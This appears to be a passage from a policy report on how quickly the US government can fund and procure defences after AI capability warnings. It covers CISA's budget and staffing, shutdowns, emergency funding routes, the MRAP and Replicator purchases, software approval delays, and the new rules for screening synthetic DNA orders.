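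News reports put the proposed 2027 cut at between $360 million and $707 million. The largest figure is the total cut from programmes that the request would shrink or end. The smallest is the net cut after transfers and other adjustments (Nextgov, *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget*, 2026). The main transfer would bring in about $300 million from the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction. But Congress divided that office's work among other parts of the department in the 2026 act, which became law 27 days after the request. Without the transfer, the request would leave roughly $2.2 billion for CISA's existing work, about 16% less than it received in 2026.

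CISA's staff shrank more steeply, from 3,395 employees in September 2024 to 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a week before the warning. Most of the recorded drop came after September 2025, although IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left* cites an Axios report that about 1,000 people had left by June 2025. These accounts are probably compatible, because many federal employees who accepted buyouts stayed on the payroll for months after they stopped working.

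The administration wrote the 2027 request before the warning, and some of the proposed cuts conflict with the order that followed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that under the request CISA would lose 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities. It would also carry out about 240 fewer penetration tests, a cut of about 60%. In these tests, CISA staff try to break into an organisation's network to find weaknesses. Two months later the order directed CISA to expand its services to the same kinds of organisation. At a November hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*, Senator Elissa Slotkin objected to cuts in the programmes that warn states and utilities. She said that in July CISA had identified a threat to water systems and briefed the states about it.

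The White House argues that the cuts return CISA to its original mission of securing cyberspace and protecting critical infrastructure. The request does add $66 million to buy monitoring tools for federal networks, and 53 new coordinators to work with the states. At the November hearing Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, declined to say whether he would ask for a larger budget, and told Slotkin, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security." He is right that money can be wasted on badly chosen tools, but his argument is a weaker defence of cutting penetration tests, because a utility with no security staff may have no other way to find its weaknesses.

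By June 2026 Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin thought CISA probably needed about 600 more people and could take a year to hire them. In September about 250 candidates were still waiting for security clearance. On 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in critical roles, expected more than 400 more in the coming months, and had waived limits on its hiring (MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026)). If all 600 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 2,900 staff, close to the 2,865 positions in the 2027 request and about 500 fewer than in September 2024.

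### When the money stops

The Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from spending money, or signing a contract that commits it, before Congress has appropriated it. It also bars them from accepting unpaid work except in emergencies involving human life or property, an exception that Congress narrowed in 1990 to cover only imminent threats. When funding lapses, an agency therefore keeps the staff it needs for such emergencies and sends most of the others home. The exception would probably cover an analyst watching an intrusion at a power company, but probably not someone planning defences against a capability that testers had just found in an AI model.

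The whole government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Department of Homeland Security shut down again from 14 February to 30 April 2026, during a dispute over immigration enforcement, according to GovCIO Media's *DHS Budget Targets Cyber Workforce, Counter-Drone Capabilities*. The two shutdowns covered 119 of the first 212 days of fiscal 2026. Stopgap funding covered nearly all the other days, so the department had no full-year budget until seven months into the fiscal year.

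Mullin told Congress that the department lost about 8% of its workforce through the shutdowns. The Congressional Research Service's figures show a net fall of about 1% between September 2025 and March 2026, partly because the immigration enforcement agency grew by more than 7,000 people. Mullin may have been counting departures without subtracting new hires. CISA lost 28% of its staff over the same six months, but buyouts and layoffs explain much of that, and how much the shutdowns contributed is unknown.

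During the spring shutdown, the department paid salaries with about $8.6 billion of the $10 billion that a 2025 law had given it for border support. It paid law enforcement officers at first, and other staff as well from early April. It could do this quickly because Congress had already provided the money for several years and for a broad purpose. The same law gave $191 billion to seven parts of the department, but CISA was not one of them.

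### Stopgaps and the 2027 budget

The federal government began fiscal 2027 on a continuing resolution that mostly keeps spending at 2026 levels. Such resolutions usually bar new programmes, but Congress can allow particular ones by adding an exception, known as an anomaly. Agencies tend to slow hiring and contract awards while they wait for a full budget (Mondaq, *FY2027 Federal Funding*, 2026).

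This arrangement has one advantage for CISA: the 2026 level is $118 million higher than the administration's 2027 request, so a delay in passing the budget also delays the proposed cut. CISA can probably continue an existing service, such as scanning utilities' networks for flaws, and might expand it a little within the same total. A programme to put new monitoring devices in hospitals would need an anomaly.

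None of the twelve spending bills for 2027 had become law by 30 November. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds of the Senate Appropriations Committee expected another stopgap lasting into February or March (Trapnell (2026), *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House proposed extending funding to 31 March. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Some of them wanted a shorter extension, and some wanted to use the bill to restrict funding for the war in Iran. If Congress does not agree on a bill by 11 December, the department could have its third funding lapse of the year.

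In late November the White House sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wanted in the next stopgap, which was a chance to pay for new cyber defences in 2027 without waiting for a full budget. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the list included $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $2 billion for NASA's Artemis programme and more than $20 billion for submarines. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions a provision on hemp. Neither account mentions money for CISA or the clearinghouse, though the full list may contain smaller items.

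Some legal powers now expire on the same date as the funding. The September stopgap renewed the 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, but only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A bank's lawyers who hesitated to rely on that protection in July still had no lasting assurance in December.

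### Authority without money for the states

State and local governments run many of the systems that are hardest to defend. The 2021 infrastructure law gave them $1 billion in cybersecurity grants over four years, ending in 2025. In January 2026 congressional negotiators proposed reauthorising the programme, but only until the end of the fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

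Renewing the programme allowed the government to make grants but provided no new money for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026) quotes a proposal by Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, to put $2 billion into the grants over three to four years. In March, New York set cybersecurity rules for water systems, along with a state grant fund and a team of civil servants to help utilities comply. A utility in a state without such a fund would have to raise its charges or wait for federal money.

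### The quick routes

Officials who cannot wait for a budget have a few other places to look.

| Route | Money available | Main limit after an AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer between accounts | A small share of each account | Takes money from other work |
| Technology Modernization Fund | $5 million of new money in 2026 | Serves federal agencies only |
| Cyber Response and Recovery Fund | $100 million over five years | Needs a specific incident |
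| Anomaly in a stopgap | Whatever Congress agrees | Depends on the next stopgap |
| Supplemental appropriation | Whatever Congress agrees | Usually follows visible harm |

**Transfers.** An appropriations act also limits how an agency may use its money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026) explains. The department's acts have traditionally let it move up to 5% out of an account, provided that no account grows by more than 10% and that it notifies Congress first. CISA's operations account is roughly $2 billion, so the 10% limit would let it receive about $200 million. But the money would have to come from another part of the department, whose leaders would object. Congress can move money more freely. In the 2026 bill it reallocated $146 million from earlier appropriations to CISA's core work, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

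**The Technology Modernization Fund**, which Congress created in 2017, pays civilian federal agencies to replace old computer systems. It has put more than $1.1 billion into 74 projects, or about $15 million each, so the $5 million that Congress added for 2026 would cover about a third of an average project. MeriTalk reports that since May 2025 the fund has given priority to agencies that will repay the full amount, though it may accept less for urgent cybersecurity work. For 2027, the White House asked for no new money and proposed letting agencies transfer up to $100 million a year of unspent funds into it, but the House and Senate bills depart from that plan. The fund could help an agency replace a server it cannot patch, but it cannot help a hospital. Its legal authority also depends on the next stopgap funding bill.

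The 2021 infrastructure law gave CISA a standing reserve, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, in five annual instalments of $20 million, the last in fiscal 2026. CISA can use it to look for intruders, assess weaknesses, replace damaged equipment and give grants to public or private organisations. To release the money, the Homeland Security secretary must declare a significant incident after consulting the National Cyber Director. The secretary must first find that a specific incident has happened or is likely to happen imminently, and that other resources are probably not enough.

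A warning could therefore release the fund before any attack, but only if it pointed to a particular one. If intelligence agencies learned that a criminal group was about to use an AI tool against several named water utilities, the secretary could probably make the declaration. But a test showing that a new model can take over pump controllers does not identify an attacker, a target or a date. The department does not appear to have made such a declaration, so the fund is probably untested. The fund is also small, since $100 million split equally among the country's roughly 150,000 public water systems would give each less than $700.

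### The 2020 coronavirus supplemental

Congress can approve money quickly. On 24 February 2020 the White House asked for $2.5 billion to respond to the new coronavirus, about half of it from existing funds. Congress approved $8.3 billion, with only three members opposed across both chambers, and President Trump signed the bill on 6 March, 11 days after the request.

Several conditions made this possible. The virus was already spreading in the United States, where the first reported death came on 29 February, and share prices had fallen sharply that week. Every member of Congress had constituents who might fall ill. The request was also easy to understand, because the money would go mostly to existing health agencies for vaccines, tests and state health departments. Nobody had to set up a new programme or agree on a new power first.

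The response looks slower if the count starts on 31 December 2019, when Chinese authorities reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia. The administration took 55 days from that report to make its request, so most of the 66 days passed before Congress had anything to vote on. Health officials could act a little earlier because they had a standing reserve of about $105 million for infectious diseases, which they began to draw on in late January. The reserve's terms are looser than those of CISA's fund because they cover preparation for an outbreak that is likely to happen soon.

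Most of those conditions would be missing after an AI test result. The result would show a danger that had not yet harmed anyone, and the evidence might be classified. Members of Congress would reasonably ask how the money would reduce the risk, and officials might not know, because the usual shortage is of technicians to install patches.

Even visible disruption does not guarantee quick funding. In November 2026 technical problems grounded flights across the country, and the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion in emergency money to overhaul air traffic control. Members of both parties were sceptical, and leading committee members demanded a detailed briefing on the cause before approving anything, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). The request was about twenty times as large as the one in 2020 and would pay for years of construction. A smaller request for an existing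 service, such as more penetration tests for utilities, would have a better chance.

The timing of CISA's hiring waiver also suggests that officials respond more to disruption than to test results. The White House announced the waiver 232 days after the Mythos Preview warning. By then banks, airlines and federal agencies had suffered a string of outages, which a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, attributed to patches for flaws that AI had found. CISA had started hiring before the outages, so they do not explain the whole effort.

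## Buying equipment: armoured vehicles in 2007 and drones since 2023

Once a government has the money for a defence, it still has to buy the equipment. A new device needs a company that can make it and a factory with spare capacity. The fullest record of how long such purchases take comes from the Pentagon, because GAO audits its costliest programmes every year.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that 43 major programmes had taken an average of 132 months (eleven years) to reach initial operational capability. At that point, some units usually have a working minimum version and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 programmes that had not reached that point expected to take 149 months on average, which may be optimistic. Eight programmes had postponed tests or production decisions in the past year without announcing a comparable delay to delivery,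 and six had no current delivery date.

These are the Pentagon's most expensive projects, such as submarines, aircraft and satellites, so the averages would badly overstate the time needed to buy a few hundred network sensors. But smaller purchases go through many of the same steps. A military service writes a requirement and puts the programme into the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan. The first money may arrive about two years later. Companies compete for a development contract, the winner builds prototypes, and engineers and then troops test them before full production starts.

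Officials fix a weapon's requirements before anyone designs it, so one that takes a decade to build can be obsolete when it arrives. During GAO's review, the Pentagon ended or was preparing to end three programmes that had been in development for more than five, seven and thirteen years. In June GAO also criticised the incentives in the budget process, under which officials who do not commit their money quickly may lose it to another programme.

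Congress created a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and purchases that should take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 large programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 depended on several technologies that were not ready. Most of those still on the route still depend on unready technologies. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in the 1970s, started with mature technology and reached full production within five years.

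### Armoured vehicles for Iraq

The Pentagon's best-known fast purchase is the mine-resistant ambush protected vehicle (MRAP), a heavy armoured truck whose V-shaped hull deflects the blast of a bomb buried in the road. Most of the dates here come from *Defense Acquisitions* (Sullivan 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress on the programme.

| Date | Months since the request | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | 0 | Marine commanders make an urgent request for 1,169 armoured vehicles |
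| November 2006 | 21 | The Marine Corps awards a first contract without competition |
| February 2007 | 24 | Production starts; contracts with competing makers follow at about the same time |
| May 2007 | 27 | Defense Secretary Robert Gates makes the MRAP the Pentagon's top purchase |
| October 2007 | 32 | The vehicles reach initial operational capability |
| December 2007 | 34 | Monthly production passes 1,000 |
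| June 2008 | 40 | Developmental and operational tests end |
| July 2009 | 53 | 13,848 vehicles are in Iraq and Afghanistan |

The whole process took about a quarter of the ordinary average time, but two-thirds of it passed before anyone signed a contract. The Marine Corps first answered the request with Humvees, its standard light vehicles, fitted with extra armour. This was a reasonable stopgap because armoured Humvees were already in production. But a Humvee's flat underside takes the full force of a blast from below, and commanders kept asking for something better for the next 18 months. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2008 that officials had known before the 2003 invasion of Iraq about both the mine threat and the availability of mine-resistant vehicles.

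Once the Marine Corps wanted the vehicles, it moved quickly. It gave the first contract to a single company because the need was urgent, and ordered 144 vehicles under it, though GAO reported 280 in an earlier review. The first vehicles arrived three months later. Meanwhile, the Marine Corps held a competition for the rest and signed contracts with nine companies, promising to buy at least four test vehicles from each. It was left with seven suppliers after ending two of those contracts, one because the company could not deliver its test vehicles on time and the other because the vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements.

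Gates made the armoured vehicles a priority in a memo of 2 May 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service (2007). Reports appeared on 4 June that he had also approved a "DX" rating, the highest priority available for defence orders. Production figures in Sullivan's testimony show how long the factories then took to increase output.

| Month | Vehicles made that month | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
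| February 2007 | 10 | 10 |
| May 2007 | 60 | 137 |
| August 2007 | 168 | 517 |
| October 2007 | 453 | 1,278 |
| December 2007 | 1,187 | 3,305 |
| February 2008 | 1,425 | 5,658 |
| May 2008 | 1,079 | 9,049 |
| December 2008 | 514 | 14,700 |
| April 2009 | 200 | 15,775 |

The Pentagon wanted 1,300 vehicles a month from December 2007 but reached that rate only in February 2008. Tyres were one reason the increase took more than half a year. The Department of Defense (2007) told reporters that American factories could make about 1,000 suitable tyres a month in June 2007. Each vehicle needs at least four, so that was enough for at most 250 vehicles. The Pentagon paid to expand tyre and steel production, and the Army secretary waived a restriction so that armour plate could come from more countries.

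Uncertainty about orders also limited production. In August 2007 a vice president of Force Protection, one of the manufacturers, told Stars and Stripes (2007) that the company had built 100 vehicles in July and could reach 300 a month by January, but could not increase production further without knowing how many vehicles to order parts for. Even so, officials from four manufacturers told GAO that their companies had together invested substantial sums of their own money, in some cases buying steel before the government had ordered the vehicles.

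### What made the vehicles fast to buy

Sullivan attributed the speed to four things: simple requirements that existing designs could meet, top priority, prompt and nearly unlimited money, and the government's decision to fit the radios and other equipment itself after delivery. He considered proven technology the biggest difference from ordinary programmes. He thought other programmes could copy the simple requirements, but not the priority or the money, because only a few programmes can come first.

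The dates support him on the existing designs, since the first vehicles arrived three months after the first contract and before Gates made them the top priority. The priority and the money probably mattered more for the thousands built later, which needed far more steel and tyres than the industry was making. Congress provided about $22.7 billion, mostly in supplemental appropriations, or roughly $1.4 million for each vehicle produced by July 2009.

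The Pentagon also tested the vehicles while it was buying them, and ordered thousands before operational testing had begun. Early tests checked whether the hull protected the crew, and later ones added the radios, stronger explosives and 12,000 miles of driving. The risk of ordering early was reasonable for a truck, because a vehicle that survived the blast tests was already better than a Humvee, even if its steering later needed work. It would be harder to accept for a security product that might shut down a hospital's network.

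Buying the vehicles so quickly caused problems. They were heavy and poor off the road, which mattered more in Afghanistan, so the Pentagon began buying an all-terrain version. Mechanics had to learn several makers' designs, and in 2009 nobody had yet worked out what the fleet would cost to maintain. The threat was also changing, and on 31 July 2007, before the first version had reached initial operational capability, the Marine Corps invited bids for a second one to withstand bombs that fire a slug of metal through armour.

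Economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that MRAPs had saved few more lives than cheaper, medium-weight armoured vehicles would have. Defenders of the programme disputed their use of the data. Even if Rohlfs and Sullivan are right, speed was not the problem, because a cheaper vehicle that already existed could have arrived at least as fast.

In July 2009, about 2,400 more vehicles had been produced than were in the field. Some of these were probably for testing or training. Those bound for the war had to go to a government facility in Charleston, South Carolina, to get radios and other equipment, and then be transported overseas. Production figures therefore overstate how many vehicles have reached soldiers.

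### Replicator and the counter-drone effort

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones in the air and at sea within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology companies, ran the effort with about $1 billion over two fiscal years. Its first choice was the Switchblade 600, an existing small flying munition made by AeroVironment. Replicator followed part of the MRAP approach by buying proven designs from several suppliers.

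The Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones, not thousands, by the August 2025 deadline, according to press reports. It did not publish a full count. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen drones were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to manufacture in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different makers at once. It moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

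The clearest difference between Replicator and the MRAP was the software problem. An MRAP was useful as soon as it had a driver and a radio, while Replicator was meant to let one operator direct many drones together, which nobody had yet done reliably on that scale. Replicator's budget was also about a twentieth of what Congress provided for the armoured vehicles. Supporters could fairly say that even a few hundred drones in two years is fast by Pentagon standards, though Replicator had the advantage of starting with drones that companies had already developed.

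In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave Replicator a second goal, protecting military bases from small drones. He set a target of 24 months from the day Congress approved the money, which excluded the wait for funding. His successor, Pete Hegseth, created a joint task force in August 2025 to lead the counter-drone work. In January 2026, about 16 months after Austin's decision, the task force announced its first purchase for this second goal, two systems that use an interceptor drone to catch intruding drones in a net.

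The Pentagon has since tried to buy small attack drones in much larger numbers through a separate programme, Drone Dominance, in which suppliers compete in repeated trials and the winners receive orders. Since October 2026 the government's stopgap funding law has made another such surge harder to start. Without a specific exception, the usual bar on new programmes also covers multi-year contracts and higher production rates at the Pentagon, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's guide to the law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* gives fiscal 2026 production rates as the ceiling. These restrictions would have covered nearly everything that made MRAP procurement fast.

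### Four shortcuts and their limits

Officials who need equipment sooner than the ordinary process allows have several legal tools, each with its own condition.

| Shortcut | Trigger | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Other transaction agreement | A research or prototype project | Needs money that Congress has already provided |
| Rapid acquisition authority | The defense secretary's written finding of an urgent gap | Applies to military needs, with a yearly cap |
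| Urgent sole-source contract | Delay would seriously harm the government | Normally lasts no more than a year |
| Defense Production Act priority order | The purchase serves national defence | Cannot create factory capacity |

**Other transaction agreements** suit a company that has never worked for the government, because it can negotiate accounting and intellectual property terms that a normal contract would fix. A Pentagon prototype project must usually include such a company or a small business, or the companies involved must pay part of the cost. If the Pentagon chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can order production without a new competition. The Department of Homeland Security has had similar powers, which Congress has usually renewed for short periods. These agreements can cut months from the paperwork, but they don't solve technical problems with the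 prototype.

Rapid acquisition authority dates from 2002 and lets the defense secretary set aside many purchasing rules to fix a gap that has caused combat casualties or is likely to. The goal is a contract within 15 days. Congress later extended it to gaps exposed by cyberattacks, including gaps likely to cause deaths, destroyed property or economic damage. Because the wording covers likely harm, a secretary could probably use the authority after an AI evaluation led to a warning about military networks, but it would not help a town buy new pump controllers.

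Any agency can use an urgent sole-source contract, like the first one for the MRAP, to buy without full competition. The agency must justify the contract in writing and still seek offers from as many companies as practicable. It cannot legally cite its own lack of advance planning as the justification, so an agency that waited months after a warning to look for a supplier would risk protests from companies it left out.

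The Defense Production Act lets the government move priority orders ahead of others in a supplier's queue. Suppose a steel mill has orders from a carmaker, a shipyard building for the Navy and a maker of armoured vehicles. The carmaker's order is unrated, the shipyard's has the ordinary defence rating, DO, and the vehicle maker's has the higher rating, DX. If the mill cannot fill all three on time, it must serve the vehicle maker first and the carmaker last. A company that receives a rated order must pass the rating on to its own suppliers, such as the firm that makes its bolts.

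Congress has extended the law's definition of national defence to natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* notes, and to the protection of critical infrastructure. The government could therefore probably give a priority rating to orders of monitoring devices for hospitals or water utilities, which would help if other customers were ahead of them in the queue.

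But a priority order cannot make a factory produce beyond its capacity. Young (2007), testifying for the Pentagon about the MRAP, said that ratings "do not resolve fundamental production capacity shortfalls". A separate power in the Act lets the government lend money or promise purchases so that companies expand, but this takes longer. In October 2026 President Trump said he would use the Act to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output. Tom Kloza, an adviser to the fuel company Gulf Oil, told CBS News that American refineries had no spare capacity and that bringing a unit back into service takes "months and calendar quarters".

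### Whether the Defense Production Act is in force

The Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but probably only until 11 December. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals by Congress since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years. One lapse lasted from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Another began in October 2025, during the government shutdown, and ended that November.

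Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that the law that revived the Act extended it only until 30 January 2026. Congress then extended it to 30 September in the annual defence policy law, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The September stopgap extended it again. The text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lists this last extension next to items that run to 11 December.

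During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one, the law firm Haynes Boone explained during the 2025 gap. They can arguably still place rated orders under an open-ended contract that already carried the rating. Under this type of contract, which the Marine Corps signed with its nine vehicle makers, the terms are fixed and the government orders quantities later. An agency that had signed one for network sensors before a lapse could probably keep buying them with priority. Nobody appears to have tested this reading in court.

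A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, offers a longer-term fix. It would change how the government carries out the Defense Production Act (DPA), including the committee of agencies that is supposed to coordinate the law's use. That committee now mainly reports on priority orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

### The Pentagon's changes of 2025 and 2026

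The Trump administration has tried to speed up the ordinary process so that fewer purchases need a shortcut. In March 2025 the defence secretary told the Pentagon to prefer a separate software route when developing software for weapons, and in April an executive order called for a review of purchasing rules. Two memos on 7 November 2025 changed how the Pentagon approves requirements and renamed its purchasing system the "Warfighting Acquisition System". The annual defence law passed in December added competition and a stronger preference for commercial products.

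The Acquisition Transformation Strategy, also from November 2025, calls for managers to oversee a group of related weapons and move effort between them. Previously, each weapon had its own programme. The strategy also notes that the Pentagon has no fully funded way to combine commercial products into a working system within 24 months of a commander's request, and proposes to look for one. Twenty-four months would be fast for the Pentagon, but open-weight models would probably match the capability that prompted a warning well before then.

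GAO has not yet measured any improvement. In its 2026 assessment, the expected time from a programme's start to delivery rose to just over twelve years. This is weak evidence against the reforms, because the figure mostly covers programmes that began years before them and could stay high for a decade even if every new programme went well. The choices programmes make when they start are more useful because they show up sooner. In 2025 and 2026 more of the largest programmes entered the five-year route, still with immature technology.

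GAO recommended that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start of rapid programmes, or develop the immature parts separately. The Pentagon agreed, but it had agreed with many of GAO's earlier recommendations without fully carrying them out. Most of the programmes GAO surveyed also reported staffing problems and had not replaced the purchasing staff they lost. This could slow reforms that leave more decisions to managers.

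Congress may change the purchasing rules again. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), the House passed its fiscal 2027 defence policy bill in July, but the Senate had not passed its version by late October. The chambers still had to agree on purchasing reforms and on the Pentagon's rights to repair the equipment it buys. On 3 December the law firm Akin still listed the bill as unfinished.

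### Buying defensive software

After an AI warning about cyberattacks, the most likely purchase is software, such as a tool that scans code for flaws or watches a network for intruders. Unlike armoured vehicles, software needs no tyres or steel, and a company can supply another copy at almost no cost. Agencies can also buy it quickly, because they already have agreements with large resellers that let them order licences in days or weeks.

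Software can still take as long to field as a weapon when the government commissions it from scratch. OCX, the control system for the newest GPS satellites, had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the Air Force's purchasing chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO had found in 2019 that the developers were not using feedback from its future operators, so unresolved problems piled up. Buying existing products avoids most of this risk, as buying existing vehicles did in 2007.

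When an agency buys an existing product, the delay usually comes after the contract is signed. A federal agency may not connect new software to its network until a senior official grants an "authority to operate". Staff decide how much harm a breach would cause, choose and install matching safeguards, and have assessors check them. The official reads the results and accepts the remaining risk. The process commonly takes months and sometimes more than a year. Weapons programmes also go through cybersecurity tests, which start with planning and end with testers posing as attackers against a trained unit.

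In an example with invented figures, an agency wants an AI tool to look for flaws in its own software. It places the order in two weeks under an existing contract, security staff take five months to approve the tool, and technicians take another two months to connect it to the agency's code. An emergency contract could save at most two of the roughly 32 weeks. Accepting an assessment that another agency had already done would save far more, and the rules allow officials to do this but don't require it.

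Security officials have good reason to be careful. In 2020 Russian hackers reached several US agencies, including the Treasury, by hiding malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a product the agencies had bought to monitor their own networks. A tool that reads all of an agency's code would be at least as attractive a target. Officials could shorten the wait without much extra risk by first running the tool on a copy of the code, on machines with no connection to the live network. It could then find flaws before anyone has approved it for wider use.

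The Pentagon said in 2025 that it would speed up these approvals through a scheme called Software Fast Track, which relies more on evidence from suppliers and on automated checks. There is no published record yet of how much time this or the other reforms save.

A private hospital does not need a federal authorisation, but its technicians still have to make the tool work with the hospital's existing systems. Some scanners and infusion pumps use old operating systems that cannot run modern security software, and a manufacturer may refuse to support a device if the hospital installs anything on it. In those cases the hospital has to buy and install separate equipment to monitor the device's network traffic.

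## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order could adopt a useful biological defence with software that already exists. Laboratories routinely buy custom DNA and RNA (together called nucleic acids) online. Before shipping an order, the supplier can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This check, called synthesis screening, matters more as AI improves, because a model can propose a design but someone still has to make the physical molecule.

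### What a supplier checks

Screening software compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff look into suspicious customers. The supplier then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. For example, if a university team working on a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus, the software flags the order, and a biologist at the company contacts the university to confirm that the team exists and has permission for the work. If the answers are satisfactory, the gene arrives a few days late. Most orders match nothing in the databases and go through automatically.

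Many of the large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, but some suppliers don't, and price competition discourages screening. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri, that the cost of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because each near match takes up a highly paid employee's time. As a hypothetical example, an average screening cost of $5 would add 1% to the price of a $500 gene but 10% to the price of a $50 one. As genes get cheaper, suppliers that don't screen can therefore undercut those that do by a larger percentage.

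Screening software also needs regular updates. In October 2025 a study in Science revealed a flaw that the screening companies had fixed before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims by 2030 for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to Monrad and colleagues (2026) in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They warn that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, so governments should treat it as one defence among several.

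### From voluntary guidance to a grant condition

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused. Private groups had written screening software by the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the US government's first guidance for suppliers, the voluntary *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), 320 days after a draft that drew only 22 responses. HHS replaced it 13 years later with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which was also voluntary.

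An older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Double-Edged DNA*, preferred voluntary guidelines because regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology changes. That worry is reasonable, but even the government's voluntary guidance went 13 years without revision.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write stronger screening guidance. OSTP published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) six months later. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), the main federal funders of biology were to require researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

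| Date | Days since the first developer precaution | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | −570 | Biden's AI order calls for a screening framework |
| 29 April 2024 | −388 | OSTP publishes the framework |
| 26 April 2025 | −26 | Funders are due to start applying it |
| 5 May 2025 | −17 | Trump orders a revision or replacement |
| 22 May 2025 | 0 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger biological safeguards |
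| 17 July 2025 | 56 | OpenAI takes a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent |
| 3 August 2025 | 73 | OSTP's 90-day deadline passes |
| 3 June 2026 | 377 | Heads of AI and DNA companies call for mandatory screening |
| 5 November 2026 | 532 | The White House issues the new policy |
| October 2027 | about 870 | The policy is due to be fully in force |

It is unclear which rules applied between the order and the new policy. ChinaTalk describes the 2024 framework as dropped in 2025, but in its own notice, on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page, the government promised only that agencies would revise or replace it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, treated the framework as still in force and reported that a stricter stage would begin on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to recognise sequences by what they do as well as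 by their resemblance to listed pathogens. By 2 October, the government had not published the guidance it had promised for this stage. If Ram was right, suppliers were preparing for a standard that the government replaced 23 days after it started.

ChinaTalk attributes the delay to a loss of interest and argues that the suspension of Fable 5 and other AI incidents in the summer of 2026 revived concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the administration finished a separate policy on high-risk biological research in July. The administration had staff working on biosecurity, but the screening policy came out 15 months late.

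### What the new policy requires

Most public detail on the November policy comes from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit that supports wider screening. Under the policy, anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

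The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance, but NIST will test them and their software. The companies that run the software will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. Because the government ties its payment decisions to compliance, it can also use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

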